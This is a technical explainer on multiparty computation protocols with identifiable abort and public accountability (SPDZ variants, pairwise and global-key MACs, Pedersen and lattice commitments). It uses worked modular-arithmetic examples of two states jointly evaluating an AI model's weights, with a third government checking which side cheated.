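With two parties, identifiable abort "comes for free", as Brandt puts it. Any two-party protocol with abort, including SPDZ, meets the formal definition if it instructs each party to output the other's name when its run fails. An honest State B learns nothing new from this. If both states are honest but the connection between them fails, each wrongly names the other. The definition excludes this case by assuming that messages arrive on time.

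Collecting every party's shares would not help an outsider decide between two parties who accuse each other, as Ishai and colleagues showed in 2012. In their setting, the outsider receives every share of a secret and must either rebuild the secret or name everyone who changed a share. If half of the parties may cheat, the outsider's risk of failure is more than one in four under any scheme. The cheaters can run the sharing procedure again among themselves and hand in the new shares. The outsider then has two sets of shares, each internally consistent, and cannot tell which is genuine.

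With two states, each set is a single share. The outsider sees the same kind of pair whichever state invented its share, so whatever rule it uses to decide, it would identify at least one state's cheating no more than half the time. Ishai and colleagues get around this by having the outsider assume that each party in turn is honest, and tell that party who cheated under that assumption. The outsider would then tell State A that State B cheated, and tell State B that State A cheated.

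Signatures help only if the outsider already has the right keys. Ishai and colleagues describe a scheme in which a dealer signs every share and gives all the parties the key for checking the signatures. The outsider gets this key from the parties, so a cheater can submit its own key and a false share signed to match. The outsider can then only group the parties by the key they present. If it had received the genuine key beforehand, it could reject the false share. The two states would therefore have to register their signature keys with the third government before the run.

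Even registered keys can't be used to prove that a message is missing, so the states also need a bulletin board that neither of them controls. Whoever runs the board must also be trustworthy. Kondi and Ravi warn that a malicious coordinator can drop an honest party's messages and so make the others blame that party.

The evidence must also rule out framing. An opponent must not be able to produce a valid accusation against an honest state, even by stopping midway through the protocol and showing the third government only the messages that support the accusation.

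The third government cannot assume that either state is honest. The usual guarantees hold only if at least one party is honest, and State B can rely on them because it knows that it did not cheat. But both states may have cheated separately, or they may have agreed on a false score to deceive everyone else. The third government therefore needs the strong form of publicly identifiable abort, in which anyone can use the public record to confirm the result or identify a cheater, even if both states are corrupt.

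## Protocols that name the cheater to the other participants

To name a cheater, the parties need a record, made before anyone had a reason to lie, that determines what each of them should have sent. In one technique, the parties commit to all their random numbers at the start and recompute the whole run if it fails. In another, they attach a MAC to every share, whereas SPDZ attaches one only to the sum of the shares. Recomputing a run reveals any inputs used in it, and MACs on shares lead to disputes that parties outside the dispute cannot settle. Recent protocols therefore combine the two techniques.

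### Commit and replay

A party's random tape, its input and the messages it has received determine every message it should send, so the parties can find a cheater by recomputing the run:

1. Before the run, each party commits to its random tape and publishes the key for checking its signatures.
2. During the run, each party signs every message, together with the round number and the names of the sender and recipient.
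3. If the run fails, each party opens its tape and publishes the signed messages it received.
4. Everyone replays the run from the beginning and names the first party whose signed message differs from the one its program required.

Suppose party 1 has to add the first number on its tape to a number from party 3 and send the sum to party 2. The tape begins with 40, and party 3's signed message is 18. Party 2 shows a message of 59 signed by party 1. Everyone computes 58 and names party 1, which cannot claim that party 3 sent 19 without a 19 signed by party 3. The replay must start at the beginning because one false message makes later messages differ from those in an honest run. Party 2's own messages would differ if it used the 59, even though it followed its program.

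Baum and colleagues write this procedure out as an algorithm and prove that it names an honest party only if someone forges a signature. The proof assumes that a message without a valid signature counts against the party that presents it. However, the printed algorithm compares messages before it checks signatures, so implementing it line by line would let party 2 frame party 1 by presenting an unsigned 59.

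Signatures do not help if a message is missing, so the protocol also has a complaint procedure. If party 2 receives nothing, or gets an invalid signature, it broadcasts a complaint, and party 1 must broadcast the signed message. The run continues if party 1 does so; otherwise, everyone names it as the cheater. A false complaint reveals nothing new to the cheaters, because the complaining party was entitled to the message anyway. This procedure settles disputes like the one between the king player and party 2, which SPDZ leaves open.

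Ishai and colleagues instead keep the record by broadcasting encrypted messages. The sender encrypts each message by adding unused random bits from its tape, and opens those bits only to the recipient. If the recipient complains, the sender must publish the bits. The drawback is that every message has to go over the broadcast channel, even if nobody cheats.

### Why the tapes must stay closed once there are inputs

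In the offline phase, the tapes contain only random numbers, so the parties can open them without revealing any secrets. If preparing the triples fails, the parties can open their tapes, find the cheater and throw the triples away, losing some work.

In the online phase, the same random numbers mask the inputs, so opening the tapes would expose the inputs, as publishing the shares would. State A could send one false message, accept the blame, and read State B's test questions from the opened tapes. The states would also need a fresh tape for every batch of triples. Otherwise, a failure while they prepared a new batch could expose inputs they had masked with an old one.

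Some computations have no secret inputs, such as generating random parameters for other cryptographic systems. Cohen and colleagues show that SPDZ's ordinary online phase is enough to identify cheaters in these computations, provided that the parties committed to their values in the offline phase. This result does not help the two states, because a model evaluation has secret inputs on both sides.

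### What the 2014 simulator could not explain

Opening the tapes offline is hard to prove secure, because after an abort the simulator must produce tapes that match the messages it made up earlier.

If the corrupt parties abort after receiving their shares of the triples, the simulator needs tapes for the honest parties that lead to those particular shares. Ishai and colleagues avoid this problem by delaying the output. The parties first compute a sharing of everyone's output, in which each piece carries a signature. Nobody has any output until the parties exchange the pieces, so until then the simulator can still open tapes that lead to a different output. Once the exchange begins, nobody has to open a tape, because a party that withholds its piece or announces a false one fails the signature check, which identifies it as the cheater.

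The messages are a separate problem. In oblivious transfer, an honest sender enters two messages and the corrupt receiver learns one. The simulator does not know the other, so it encrypts an arbitrary value in its place. With an ordinary ciphertext, the simulator cannot produce a tape that explains it as an encryption of any other value. Adaptively secure oblivious transfer does not have this limitation, because its simulator must already be able to explain the messages of a party that the adversary corrupts during the run. Ishai and colleagues left open whether ordinary oblivious transfer would be enough. They describe no attack on it, but without a simulator they cannot rule one out.

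Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by having the simulator run the honest parties' real programs on real random tapes, which it can then open at any time. The simulator still has to learn the corrupt parties' inputs, which it extracts from commitments that those parties made during the run. Baum and colleagues call this property "online extractability" and show that common two-message oblivious transfer protocols have it when the receiver is corrupt. The method works only if the parties whose tapes may be opened have no secret inputs, because the simulator could not run their programs without knowing those inputs.

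### A MAC on every share

In the earlier example, party 3 held 18 as its share of x and falsely opened 19. With a pairwise MAC, party 1 can check this share without knowing anything about the other shares. Call the share u. The offline phase gives party 1 two random numbers, Δ and v, which are its key, and gives party 3 the MAC

w = u·Δ + v.

Party 1 uses the same Δ for all of party 3's shares and a new v for each. If Δ = 7 and v = 50, the MAC on 18 is 126 + 50 = 176, which is 75 modulo 101. To open its share, party 3 sends 18 and 75, and party 1 recomputes the MAC. If party 3 sends 19 and 75 instead, party 1 computes 133 + 50 = 183, which is 82 modulo 101, not 75, so it rejects the share.

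To pass the check with 19, party 3 would have to send 82, so it would have to know that the MAC increases by 7. In general, if w is valid for u and w′ is valid for u′, subtracting one equation from the other gives

Δ = (w − w′)/(u − u′).

A party that can forge a MAC can therefore compute Δ. Party 3 cannot get Δ from its own MAC, because 75 fits every possible Δ. For example, 75 would also be the right MAC for Δ = 1 and v = 57, or for Δ = 2 and v = 39. Party 3 can only guess Δ, with a 1 in 101 chance of success here and a negligible chance in a large field. Party 1's key contains no information about u.

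These MACs can be added together, like those in SPDZ. To add two shares, party 3 adds their MACs and party 1 adds the two values of v. To add a public number such as 5, party 3 adds 5 to its share to get 23, and party 1 subtracts 5 × 7 from v, leaving 15. The old MAC is still valid, since 23 × 7 + 15 = 176. The parties can therefore keep the MACs up to date during additions without sending messages.

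The disadvantage is that n parties need n(n − 1) MACs for each secret value, which is two for two parties and 90 for ten.

### Two explanations for one failed check

Suppose three governments run the protocol, and State A opens a share to State B that fails State B's check. State B now knows that State A cheated, but it cannot prove this to the third government. Even if both states reveal their numbers, the third government cannot tell whether State A sent a false share or State B is lying about its key.

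| | If State A is lying | If State B is lying |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 18 | 19 |
| State B's true key | Δ = 7, v = 50 | Δ = 7, v = 43 |
| What State A opens | 19 and 75 | 19 and 75 |
| The key that State B shows | Δ = 7, v = 50 | Δ = 7, v = 50 |

The third government sees only the last two rows, which are the same in both cases. Signatures on the messages wouldn't help, because the dispute is about a key that State B never sent to anyone.

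In a larger group, the other parties also have their own keys. If party 3 broadcast 19, party 2's check would fail too, and party 2 would not have to rely on party 1's complaint. Party 3 can avoid this by broadcasting the correct share with a valid MAC for party 2 and a false one for party 1. Party 1 then rejects a share that party 2 accepts, and party 2 cannot tell whether party 3 sent a false MAC or party 1 made a false complaint. Spini and Fehr therefore describe an early protocol with pairwise MACs as offering only a very weak form of detection, in which one honest party identifies a cheater but the others may not know who it is.

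The 2012 impossibility result rules out a solution that uses only pairwise MACs. The parties need a way either to tie the key holder to its key or to check shares without depending on one party's secret key.

### Identifying cheaters in SPDZ itself

Spini and Fehr keep SPDZ's single MAC and use the encrypted shares from the offline phase only when more efficient checks do not identify the cheater.

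The n parties divide the computation into n blocks, so ten parties running a million steps would have blocks of 100,000 steps each. One party acts as king player for the block and adds up the shares as usual. At the end of the block, the parties combine all the values they opened into one random mixture, and each party broadcasts its share of the mixture. The king player compares these shares with the ones it received privately, and the others compare the total with the sums that the king player announced.

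If someone finds a difference, they accuse the party responsible. Nobody can settle the dispute, so the group adds both the accuser and the accused to a list of suspects and repeats the block with a king player who is not on the list. Every dispute involves at least one cheater, so an honest party on the list knows of a cheater even if the others do not. If everyone is on the list, the run ends, and each honest party can name a cheater, though they may name different ones. The parties repeat at most n blocks, so disputes at most double the work.

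If nobody accuses anyone but the MAC check fails, somebody must have broadcast a false share. The parties then combine the old encryptions the same way they combined the shares, and each party publishes the randomness that opens its own combined encryption. A false share does not match the opened encryption, so everyone names the same cheater. The parties see only shares of mixtures and of masked check values, which reveal no inputs.

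| Situation | Work for n parties and a computation of size \|C\| |
|---|---|
| No cheating | Order of n·\|C\| + n³ arithmetic operations and n² broadcasts |
| Disputes with the king player | At most about twice as much |
| Opening the encryptions | A further n²·\|C\| cryptographic operations |

For ten parties and a million steps, the last row is about 100 million cryptographic operations, ignoring constant factors. In this example, with a 64-bit prime, Spini and Fehr's bound on the chance that the whole procedure fails is about 1 in 4.6 trillion.

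The protocol assumes a broadcast channel and an offline phase that finished without aborting. Baum and colleagues point out that identifying cheaters in the offline phase too would require resource-intensive tools such as verifiable decryption, in which each party proves it decrypted its part correctly.

Spini and Fehr argue that a party has little reason to force the slow check, since everyone would then know that it cheated. That deterrent fails when two states dispute a private message. State A can send one share to the king player, State B, and later broadcast a different one. State B accuses it, State A denies the charge, and both states go on the list, which ends the run. The third government has only their contradictory claims about the private message. The encryptions could prove that State A cheated only if it broadcast a false share without starting a dispute, which it can easily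 avoid.

### Signatures that every party can check

The other half of the 2014 compiler runs in the online phase and uses the signed random strings described earlier. The parties run a simple protocol that is secure only if everyone follows it, and each party proves in zero knowledge that it correctly computed every message it broadcasts from its input and its string.

To make the proof, a party simulates a group of servers who share its secret string and jointly check the message. It commits to a record of what each server would see. The other parties choose fewer than a third of the records at random, and the party opens them. The opened records reveal nothing about the string, because they contain too few shares to rebuild it. If only a few records are false, they cannot change the result of the simulated check. If many are false, the random choice will probably include two that contradict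 each other, and the others then name the party. An accusation exposes no inputs, but every message needs such a proof.

In *Efficient Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort* (2016), Baum, Orsini and Scholl made these proofs unnecessary in the online phase. Their protocol uses homomorphic signatures, so a party can combine the signatures on two shares into a valid signature on the sum. When a party opens a share, all the honest parties check it with their own secret keys and get the same result. A false share therefore identifies its sender to everyone without revealing anything else.

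Preparing the signatures takes a lot of communication. According to Baum and colleagues, the offline phase takes on the order of n³ broadcasts per multiplication, because the parties have to verify about n² decryptions. For ten parties, that is on the order of a thousand broadcasts. An outside judge would also need its own checking key from the offline phase, since it could not trust one from either state.

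### Key holders who commit to their tapes

Baum and colleagues returned to simple pairwise MACs in 2024. If a check fails, the parties replay the protocol that produced the key. Each party is the sender for its own shares, and the others are receivers who hold the keys.

The parties make the MACs with vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a two-party protocol that gives the sender many values of u and w, and the receiver Δ and the matching values of v. The sender must use the same shares with every receiver, so it generates them from a short random seed. To check that the shares are the same, the receivers ask for a random linear combination of them, plus one extra random value that hides them. The sender broadcasts the result and sends each receiver a MAC on it. A sender that used different seeds passes this check with only negligible probability.

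All parties commit to their tapes, sign their messages and use the complaint procedure described above. But the sender never opens its tape after an abort, because doing so would reveal its secret shares. How the parties find the cheater depends on who reports the failure.

If a receiver reports a failed check, it broadcasts the signed messages it received and opens its tape so that everyone can recompute its key. In the example, the replay gives Δ = 7 and v = 50, and party 3's signed message contains the value 19 and the MAC 75. The MAC should be 82, so everyone names party 3. If party 3 had sent 18 and 75 and party 1 had complained anyway, the same replay would show that the check should have passed, and everyone would name party 1. An honest receiver reveals its key only when the sender has cheated, and the key contains no information about anyone's inputs.

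If the sender reports the failure, the receivers send their tapes and messages privately to the sender, because publishing the tapes could reveal values meant for only one receiver. The sender replays each conversation and finds the cheater. It then publishes only the messages it exchanged with that receiver, and the accused receiver must publish its own messages and open its tape so that everyone can check the accusation. Everyone names a receiver that refuses to cooperate, or the sender if it does not support its accusation.

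The parties also use commit and replay when they make triples. If the triple protocol itself aborts, they open their tapes for it and look for the first false message. If it finishes but the sacrifice described earlier fails, they also open all the shares they committed to. They compare these shares with the replay to identify anyone who followed the triple protocol correctly but then committed to a different share. The parties do all of this before they use the triples to hide inputs.

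With two states, each would be the sender for its own shares and the receiver for the other's. State B could open the tape that produced its key without opening the one that produced its shares. A third government that had registered both signature keys and could see all the broadcasts should be able to repeat the replay. Baum and colleagues prove that the honest participants agree on a cheater if at least one participant is honest. Their proof does not cover an outsider, such as this third government, or two states that cheat together.

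### What checking each share costs

Baum and colleagues compare their protocol with Le Mans, a 2022 protocol by Rachuri and Scholl that does not identify cheaters. Both use oblivious linear evaluation (OLE), a two-party protocol that gives the parties shares of the product of their secret numbers. One version of Le Mans requires less work in the offline phase, and another requires less in the online phase. The table lists the OLEs used and the numbers sent for one multiplication, totaled across all n parties.

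| Protocol | Identifies cheaters | Offline phase | Online phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mans, version 1 | No | n² OLEs | 12n |
| Le Mans, version 2 | No | n² OLEs and order of n | 4n |
| Baum, Orsini and Scholl (2016) | Yes | Order of n³, all broadcast | Order of n² |
| Baum and colleagues | Yes | n² OLEs and order of n² | Order of n² |

Baum and colleagues estimate that the online phase of their protocol mainly requires 2(n − 1) numbers per party for each multiplication. With ten parties, the total is 180 numbers, compared with 120 or 40 for Le Mans. With two parties, it is 4, which is no more than Le Mans needs. These counts exclude signatures. The offline phase requires 2(n − 1) more numbers per party than that of Le Mans.

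The parties can generate the OLEs from short seeds, so the communication for this part grows only logarithmically with the size of the computation. Expanding the seeds locally still takes work proportional to that size.

The figures assume that no one cheats. A cheater can send invalid messages to force the others to complain repeatedly, until all messages go over the broadcast channel and the number of rounds doubles. Even then, the offline phase needs on the order of n² broadcasts per multiplication, compared with n³ in the 2016 protocol. Baum and colleagues expect their protocol to be much faster than the earlier one, but they based this on operation counts and had no implementation to test.

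### Releasing committed inputs

Also in 2024, Cohen and colleagues found a way to identify cheaters without replaying a whole program. The parties release selected committed values in a fixed order until either the accused or the accuser has cleared itself. They call this "vindicating release". Each building block has a weaker guarantee than usual, because an abort may reveal the honest parties' inputs to that block. In the offline phase, these inputs are random numbers that the parties can throw away.

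The method starts with a way to multiply using oblivious transfer. Suppose party 1 holds 30 and party 2 holds 6. Party 2 writes its number in binary, as one 4, one 2 and no 1. For each digit, party 1 picks a random number δ and offers the messages −δ and 30 − δ. Party 2 takes the first if its digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The message it takes and δ then add up to 0 if the digit is 0 and 30 if it is 1.

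| Value of the digit | Party 2's digit | δ | Message that party 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 71 |

Each party multiplies its numbers by 1, 2 and 4 and adds the results. Party 1 gets 64 and party 2 gets 15, modulo 101. These add up to 79, which equals 30 × 6 modulo 101. A pairwise MAC has the same structure, because w and −v are shares of the product u·Δ.

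Party 1 can cheat by offering 31 − δ instead of 30 − δ for one digit. Party 2 receives a wrong message only if that digit is 1, so party 1 could learn the digit by seeing whether a later check fails. The protocol therefore encodes party 2's number with extra random digits, so that learning a few digits of the encoding reveals nothing useful.

If party 2 says the check failed, it first commits to the messages it received. Party 1 then opens both messages in every transfer. The oblivious transfer protocol commits party 1 to these messages, and all the other parties can verify them. If party 1 did not use the same number throughout, everyone names it as the cheater. If it did, party 2 opens the messages it committed to, and everyone names party 2 for the false accusation.

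The order matters for the security proof. If party 1 cheated, the simulator has already made up some of party 2's digits. To open party 2's number, it would have to find other digits that fit, which could require solving a subset-sum problem, for which no efficient general method is known. By the time party 2 has to open anything, the parties know that party 1 was honest, so the simulator avoids this problem. This is also why the protocol needs only ordinary oblivious transfer, not the adaptive kind.

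In the online phase, the parties use pairwise MACs whose keys they committed to in the offline phase. If a check fails, the key holder releases its key, and everyone can see whether the complaint was justified. Cohen and colleagues credit Baum and colleagues with observing that releasing the keys is enough and the inputs can stay secret.

Cohen and colleagues estimate the overhead by modifying MASCOT, an offline phase for SPDZ that uses oblivious transfer. Without an abort, their version sends about 50% more data than MASCOT and takes three more rounds. With an abort, it sends about twice as much and takes six more rounds. The comparison leaves out the extra overhead of broadcasting the data, although their version broadcasts everything and MASCOT uses private channels.

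Baum and colleagues say a variant of their protocol could achieve a similar result with almost no extra communication, unless a cheater forces the parties to broadcast. Cohen and colleagues accept that the other protocol scales better but expect theirs to be more efficient for small computations. Both comparisons rely on formulas, so they do not establish which protocol would run faster.

The parties cannot always release values, even in a computation that looks suitable. Cohen and colleagues also apply their method to groups that share a key for digital signatures. Once the parties begin to assemble a signature, opening the values behind it would expose the key, so each party must instead prove in zero knowledge that its contribution matches its earlier commitments. If someone cheats, the group loses that signature but can keep the key. This protocol requires about three times as much communication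 as the version without identification.

This protocol comes closest to what the two states need. Its definitions allow for passive observers, who listen to the broadcasts and receive the same verdict as the participants. The third government could be such an observer. However, the main theorem for general computations assumes that at least one active party is honest, so it does not cover the case where both states cheat.

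### Committees in large groups

All the protocols above need more communication per multiplication as the group grows. In *Multi-Committee MPC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by assuming that a fixed share of the parties is honest. They divide the computation into layers and assign each layer to a small committee, whose size does not depend on the size of the group. "Handoff gates" pass the secret values from one committee to the next. Li and colleagues first build a version with unanimous abort, then add identification by adapting Rivinius's technique of having the parties commit to their values on a public board. They also change when the parties check the values and use a king player to reduce the communication needed for openings. Theirs is the first protocol of its kind with identifiable abort whose communication per multiplication stays constant as the group grows.

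The assumption about honest parties makes small committees possible. If 10% of a very large group is honest, for example, a randomly chosen committee of 263 has less than a one in a trillion chance of consisting only of cheaters. SPDZ requires only one honest party in a group of any size, but most small committees would not include that party. Two states cannot form a smaller committee that is sure to include an honest member, because a committee of one would hold all the secrets and might be the cheater. A committee would also save nothing with only two parties, because the overhead that committees avoid comes from the size of the group.

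## Protocols that prove to an outsider who cheated

In the protocols described so far, the evidence against a cheater is often a private message or a secret key, so an outsider has to trust someone's claim about who cheated. To avoid this, each party can post commitments to all its shares on a public bulletin board before the computation starts. Anyone can then calculate the commitment that the party's next message has to match, without learning any secret, and a message that does not match proves that its sender cheated.

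### Checking one multiplication from outside

The commitments must be homomorphic, which means that anyone can combine commitments to two shares into a commitment to their sum, or turn a commitment to a share into one to a multiple of it. Pedersen commitments have this property. To commit to a share x, a party picks a random number r and publishes

gˣ·hʳ,

where g and h are public and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Multiplying two commitments adds the shares inside them, dividing subtracts them, and raising a commitment to a power multiplies its share.

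A small example uses g = 64, h = 122 and the prime 607. The shares are still modulo 101, because 64¹⁰¹ and 122¹⁰¹ both equal 1 modulo 607. The two states multiply x = 17 and y = 5 with the same triple as before, a = 30, b = 50 and c = 86. The table shows State A's side of the calculation.

| Value | State A's share | Random number | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 3 | 394 |
| y | 70 | 4 | 524 |
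| a | 12 | 1 | 391 |
| b | 9 | 2 | 208 |
| c | 33 | 5 | 82 |
| x − a | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| y − b | 61 | 2 | 271 |
| xy | 62 | 35 | 565 |

The third government sees only the last column at first. It can work out the last three commitments from the first five. For x − a, it divides 394 by 391 and gets 60, since 391 × 60 equals 394 modulo 607. State A then has to open its share of x − a by posting 28 and the random number 2. The third government computes 64²⁸ × 122² modulo 607, gets 60, and accepts the share. If State A posts 29 instead, the result is 198, which doesn't match 60, so the third government knows State A cheated. The calculation uses nothing from State B, so State A can't shift the blame to State B or be framed by it.

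State B opens its own shares, 60 and 96, in the same way. Everyone then knows that x − a is 88 and y − b is 56, and can compute the commitment to State A's share of the product:

82 × 208⁸⁸ × 391⁵⁶ × 64^(88 × 56) = 565 modulo 607.

State A's share of the product is 62 and State B's is 23, which add up to 85, or 17 × 5. Neither state has revealed its share, but each is already committed to it, so the third government can check the next step too.

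State A could cheat by finding a different random number that makes 29 fit the commitment 60. With numbers this small, it could discover by trial and error that 122 is the 78th power of 64, and then work out that 29 with the random number 24 also gives 60. In a real system the numbers are hundreds of digits long (or points on an elliptic curve), and no known method finds the power on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The secrecy of the share does not depend on computing power, because for every possible share, some random number gives 394.

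### From checking the result to naming the cheater

Baum, Damgård and Orlandi published an auditable version of SPDZ in 2014. It used one public commitment for each secret value, so an auditor could tell whether the result was correct but not who had falsified it. SPDZ's single MAC has a similar limit, since it only shows that the total is wrong. In *Catching MPC Cheaters* (2017), Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov instead used a separate commitment for each party's share of the value. Each party holds its SPDZ share, the random number that opens the commitment to that share, and the commitments to everyone else's shares.

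When nobody cheats, the online phase has the same communication and computation complexity as that of SPDZ. If a party cheats, each honest party identifies the cheaters locally, without further messages. The protocol identifies every party whose output share does not match its commitment, whereas ordinary identifiable abort requires identifying only one cheater. A third party can also identify all of them from a transcript of the run.

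Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov also addressed false inputs, which MPC normally cannot detect. Their protocol's optional "openability" feature lets a designated group of parties recover the inputs if it later emerges that someone lied about them. Fuller gives the example of a real-world event that contradicts the output. If State A's model scored as harmless and then did something a harmless model could not do, the group could open the inputs and see which weights State A had entered. The parties encrypt their inputs to the group and prove that they did so correctly. The group can also open the inputs when nobody has lied, so a state that guards its weights from one rival would have to trust several other bodies with them.

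### Lattice commitments and the problem of growing noise

Pedersen commitments slow down the encryption that SPDZ uses in its offline phase, because the two must use the same modulus and Pedersen commitments need a larger one. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with commitments that, like the encryption, are based on lattices.

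A lattice commitment to x has two parts,

c₀ = A₀·r and c₁ = A₁·r + x,

where A₀ and A₁ are public matrices and r is a list of small random numbers. To open it, a party reveals x and r. The others check both equations and also check that r is small, because without that limit a cheater could find an r for any x it liked.

Multiplying secrets can make even an honest party's r exceed this limit. In the example above, everyone raised State A's commitments to the powers 88 and 56. With lattice commitments, everyone multiplies them by 88 and 56 instead, which also multiplies r. In a real run the opened numbers can be almost as large as the modulus p, so r can grow by a factor of about p. A limit loose enough to accept an honest party's r would then accept a cheater's too. Rivinius and colleagues found that the best existing scheme for their purpose stopped being binding after a single multiplication.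 They fixed this by using a larger modulus, a multiple of p, for the part of the commitment that contains only r, while the shares stay modulo p. r doesn't keep growing over successive multiplications, because the commitment to each product is built from the fresh commitments of a new triple.

### Making sure the first commitments are true

All of this assumes that the commitments are correct. If a party could choose which share to commit to in the offline phase, it could commit to a wrong one and still pass every later check. The protocol therefore derives each share from a ciphertext that everyone can see.

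Suppose the parties have jointly created an encryption of State A's share, which is 40, though nobody knows the number yet. State A picks a random mask, say 95. It posts an encryption of 95 and a commitment to 95, with a zero-knowledge proof that both contain the same number. The parties then decrypt only the difference between the mask and the share, which is 55. State A subtracts this from its mask and gets 40. Everyone else subtracts 55 from the public commitment, which turns it into a commitment to 40. If State A's proof fails, the others mark its commitment as invalid and ignore its shares from then on.

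The joint decryption also comes with proofs. SPDZ has no proofs for this step, so a cheater can spoil a triple without being named. Rivinius and colleagues also let the judge check how the parties generate their keys, which several earlier protocols left to an unspecified setup. This check matters for two states because they have no trusted body to hand out keys.

The final output needs special treatment because of the security proof. The simulator has to commit to the honest parties' shares before it receives the output, and must later make those shares add up to the output. Earlier protocols used commitments that the simulator could open to any value with a secret trapdoor, which made the commitments larger. Rivinius and colleagues have each party make a new commitment to its final share, prove that the old and new commitments contain the same number, and open only the new one. The simulator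 can fake that proof, so the commitments need no trapdoor and can be smaller.

### What the judge can conclude

Rivinius and colleagues define the judge as an algorithm that reads the public record and nothing else. It returns a list of cheaters and either the result or the verdict "abort". The protocol is publicly accountable if, except with negligible probability:

- the list contains no honest party;
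- any result that the judge returns is correct;
- if the verdict is "abort", the list contains enough parties to have caused it.

With two parties and SPDZ's kind of sharing, "enough" means at least one. Accountability is "strong" because the three conditions hold even if every computing party is corrupt, which the third government needs. The judge names any party that fails to provide a valid opening, including one that posts nothing. The protocol goes further than the definition because the judge names every party whose posted message fails the check, even if the run succeeds without it.

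The judge checks the calculation but not the inputs, so if both states agreed to enter a harmless model in place of the real one, the judge would confirm the harmless model's score.

The guarantee also needs public parameters that neither state has chosen. In the small example, a state that chose h could have set it to the 78th power of 64 and kept the number 78. It could then have opened any commitment as any share, and the judge would have accepted the opening. Rivinius and colleagues assume that the parameters come from a random public string, that keys are registered, and that a bulletin board carries all messages.

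That board raises a question of its own, because the encrypted inputs stay on it. The weights would remain secret only as long as nobody could break the encryption, which could be a shorter time than State A would like. Rivinius and colleagues expect their protocol to withstand quantum computers, possibly after small changes, but left the detailed analysis for later. (The Pedersen version would not, since a large quantum computer could find the 78 in a real system. A state with such a machine could then open its commitments falsely during a run.)

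### What the threshold trades away

With SPDZ's additive sharing, a party that refuses to open its share stops the run, even if the judge can document the refusal. Rivinius and colleagues therefore use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any t of the n shares can rebuild a value. For t = 2, the secret is the height of a straight line at position 0, and each share is the height at another position. If the secret is 17 and the line rises by 8 at each step, three parties hold 25, 33 and 41. If party 3 opens 42 instead of 41, the value fails the check against its commitment and the other two parties ignore it. They extend the line back from 33 and 25 to 17, and the computation continues.

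The same property lets any t parties rebuild the secrets behind everyone's back. The table shows the result for nine parties and for two.

| Parties | Shares needed (t) | Cheaters who cannot stop the run | Colluders who cannot read the secrets | Cheaters named on an abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | up to 8 | at least 1 |
| 9 | 6 | up to 3 | up to 5 | at least 4 |
| 9 | 5 | up to 4 | up to 4 | at least 5 |
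| 9 | 3 | up to 6 | up to 2 | at least 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Six out of nine matches a choice that Rivinius and colleagues suggest for elections, where a third of the servers should not be able to force a new vote. Public accountability holds in every row, even where privacy or robustness is lost.

Two parties cannot make this trade, because with t = 1 State B would hold State A's weights from the start. The states would have to choose t = 2, which gives an accountable protocol with no robustness.

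Larger groups could instead exclude the cheater and restart. Rivinius and colleagues reject this for several reasons. In an auction, a bidder who saw the outcome of the failed run could change its bid. Another layer of secret sharing can hide that outcome, but the work may still grow by a factor of n if each new run exposes only one more cheater. The parties would also need new triples for each smaller group, and everyone who supplied an input would have to supply it again, which would inconvenience voters in an election.

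### One hidden key for everyone's tags

Public commitments make every check expensive, so Rivinius returned to MACs in 2025. A pairwise MAC is cheap, but its key belongs to one party, and outsiders can't tell whether the sender or the key holder is lying. The new protocol uses one global key α that no single party knows. Party i's share xᵢ gets the tag

τ = α·xᵢ + PRF(k, counter).

A pseudorandom function (PRF) takes a secret key k and a counter and produces numbers that look random to anyone without k. These numbers replace the separate random numbers v in the pairwise MACs. Here, k is a set of keys, one held by each party, and the parties' PRF outputs are added together.

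The protocol runs as follows:

1. Each party j picks its own share αⱼ of the global key and its own PRF key kⱼ, and commits to them.
2. In the offline phase, party i encrypts its share xᵢ under its own public key. Each party j multiplies the ciphertext by αⱼ and adds an encryption of its PRF output. Extra noise in the encryption hides αⱼ and kⱼ. Party i decrypts the results and adds them up to get its tag.
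3. In the online phase, the parties add and multiply as in SPDZ and update the tags along with the shares. When a party opens a share, it posts the share openly and the tag in encrypted form.
4. After the last multiplication, all parties publish their αⱼ and kⱼ. Anyone can now check the tags.
5. The parties open the output under a second key.

Suppose State A has to open the share 28, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. State A's part of α is 5 and State B's is 18, so α is 23. The PRF outputs for this share are 30 and 47. State A's part of the tag is 5 × 28 + 30, or 69, and State B's part is 18 × 28 + 47, or 46. The tag is their sum, 14. Once the keys are public, the third government computes 23 × 28 + (30 + 47) and also gets 14. If State A had posted 29 with the same tag, the third government would have computed 37 and named State A.

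State B could try to frame State A by adding 48 instead of 47 in step 2. State A would end up with the tag 15, and its correct value, 28, would later look false. To prevent this, the third government recomputes the ciphertexts from step 2 with the published keys before checking the tags. State B's ciphertext would not match, so the third government would blame State B. It can settle this dispute, which pairwise MACs leave open, because State B has committed to its part of the key and sent a ciphertext that depends on it.

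The check needs only three numbers from each party, plus the information that opens their commitments, no matter how many tags there are. Rivinius designed the protocol for outsourced computation, in which clients with little computing power send their inputs to a group of servers and want to check the result. A client needs only a few PRF evaluations for each input. The commitment-based protocols also allow this kind of check, but they require much more computation.

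### Why the keys stay secret until the end

As in SPDZ, anyone who knows α can forge a tag. To open 29 instead of 28, State A would add 23 to its tag of 14 and get 37, the tag the third government expects for 29. State A wouldn't need the PRF keys. The parties can therefore publish α only after every share it protects is on the board.

The parties can't safely open the output before checking the tags, because a cheater could have changed it, and a falsified output might reveal something about the inputs. They also can't wait until after they publish α, because anyone could then forge the output's tag. Rivinius solves this with a random mask that carries tags under both α and a second key, ω. Suppose the output is 58 and the mask is 20. The parties open only the difference, 38, which reveals nothing about the output. They publish α and check everything up to that point. Then they open the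 mask with its tags under ω, add it to 38 to recover the output, and publish ω so that anyone can check the mask.

Either state could refuse to publish its part of α. Nobody could then compute α, and all the tags would be useless. But a judge could see from the board whose part was missing and name that state as responsible, as with any other missing message. The state could not substitute a false part, because it had committed to the true one. Refusing at this stage would also gain the state nothing, since the output would still be masked.

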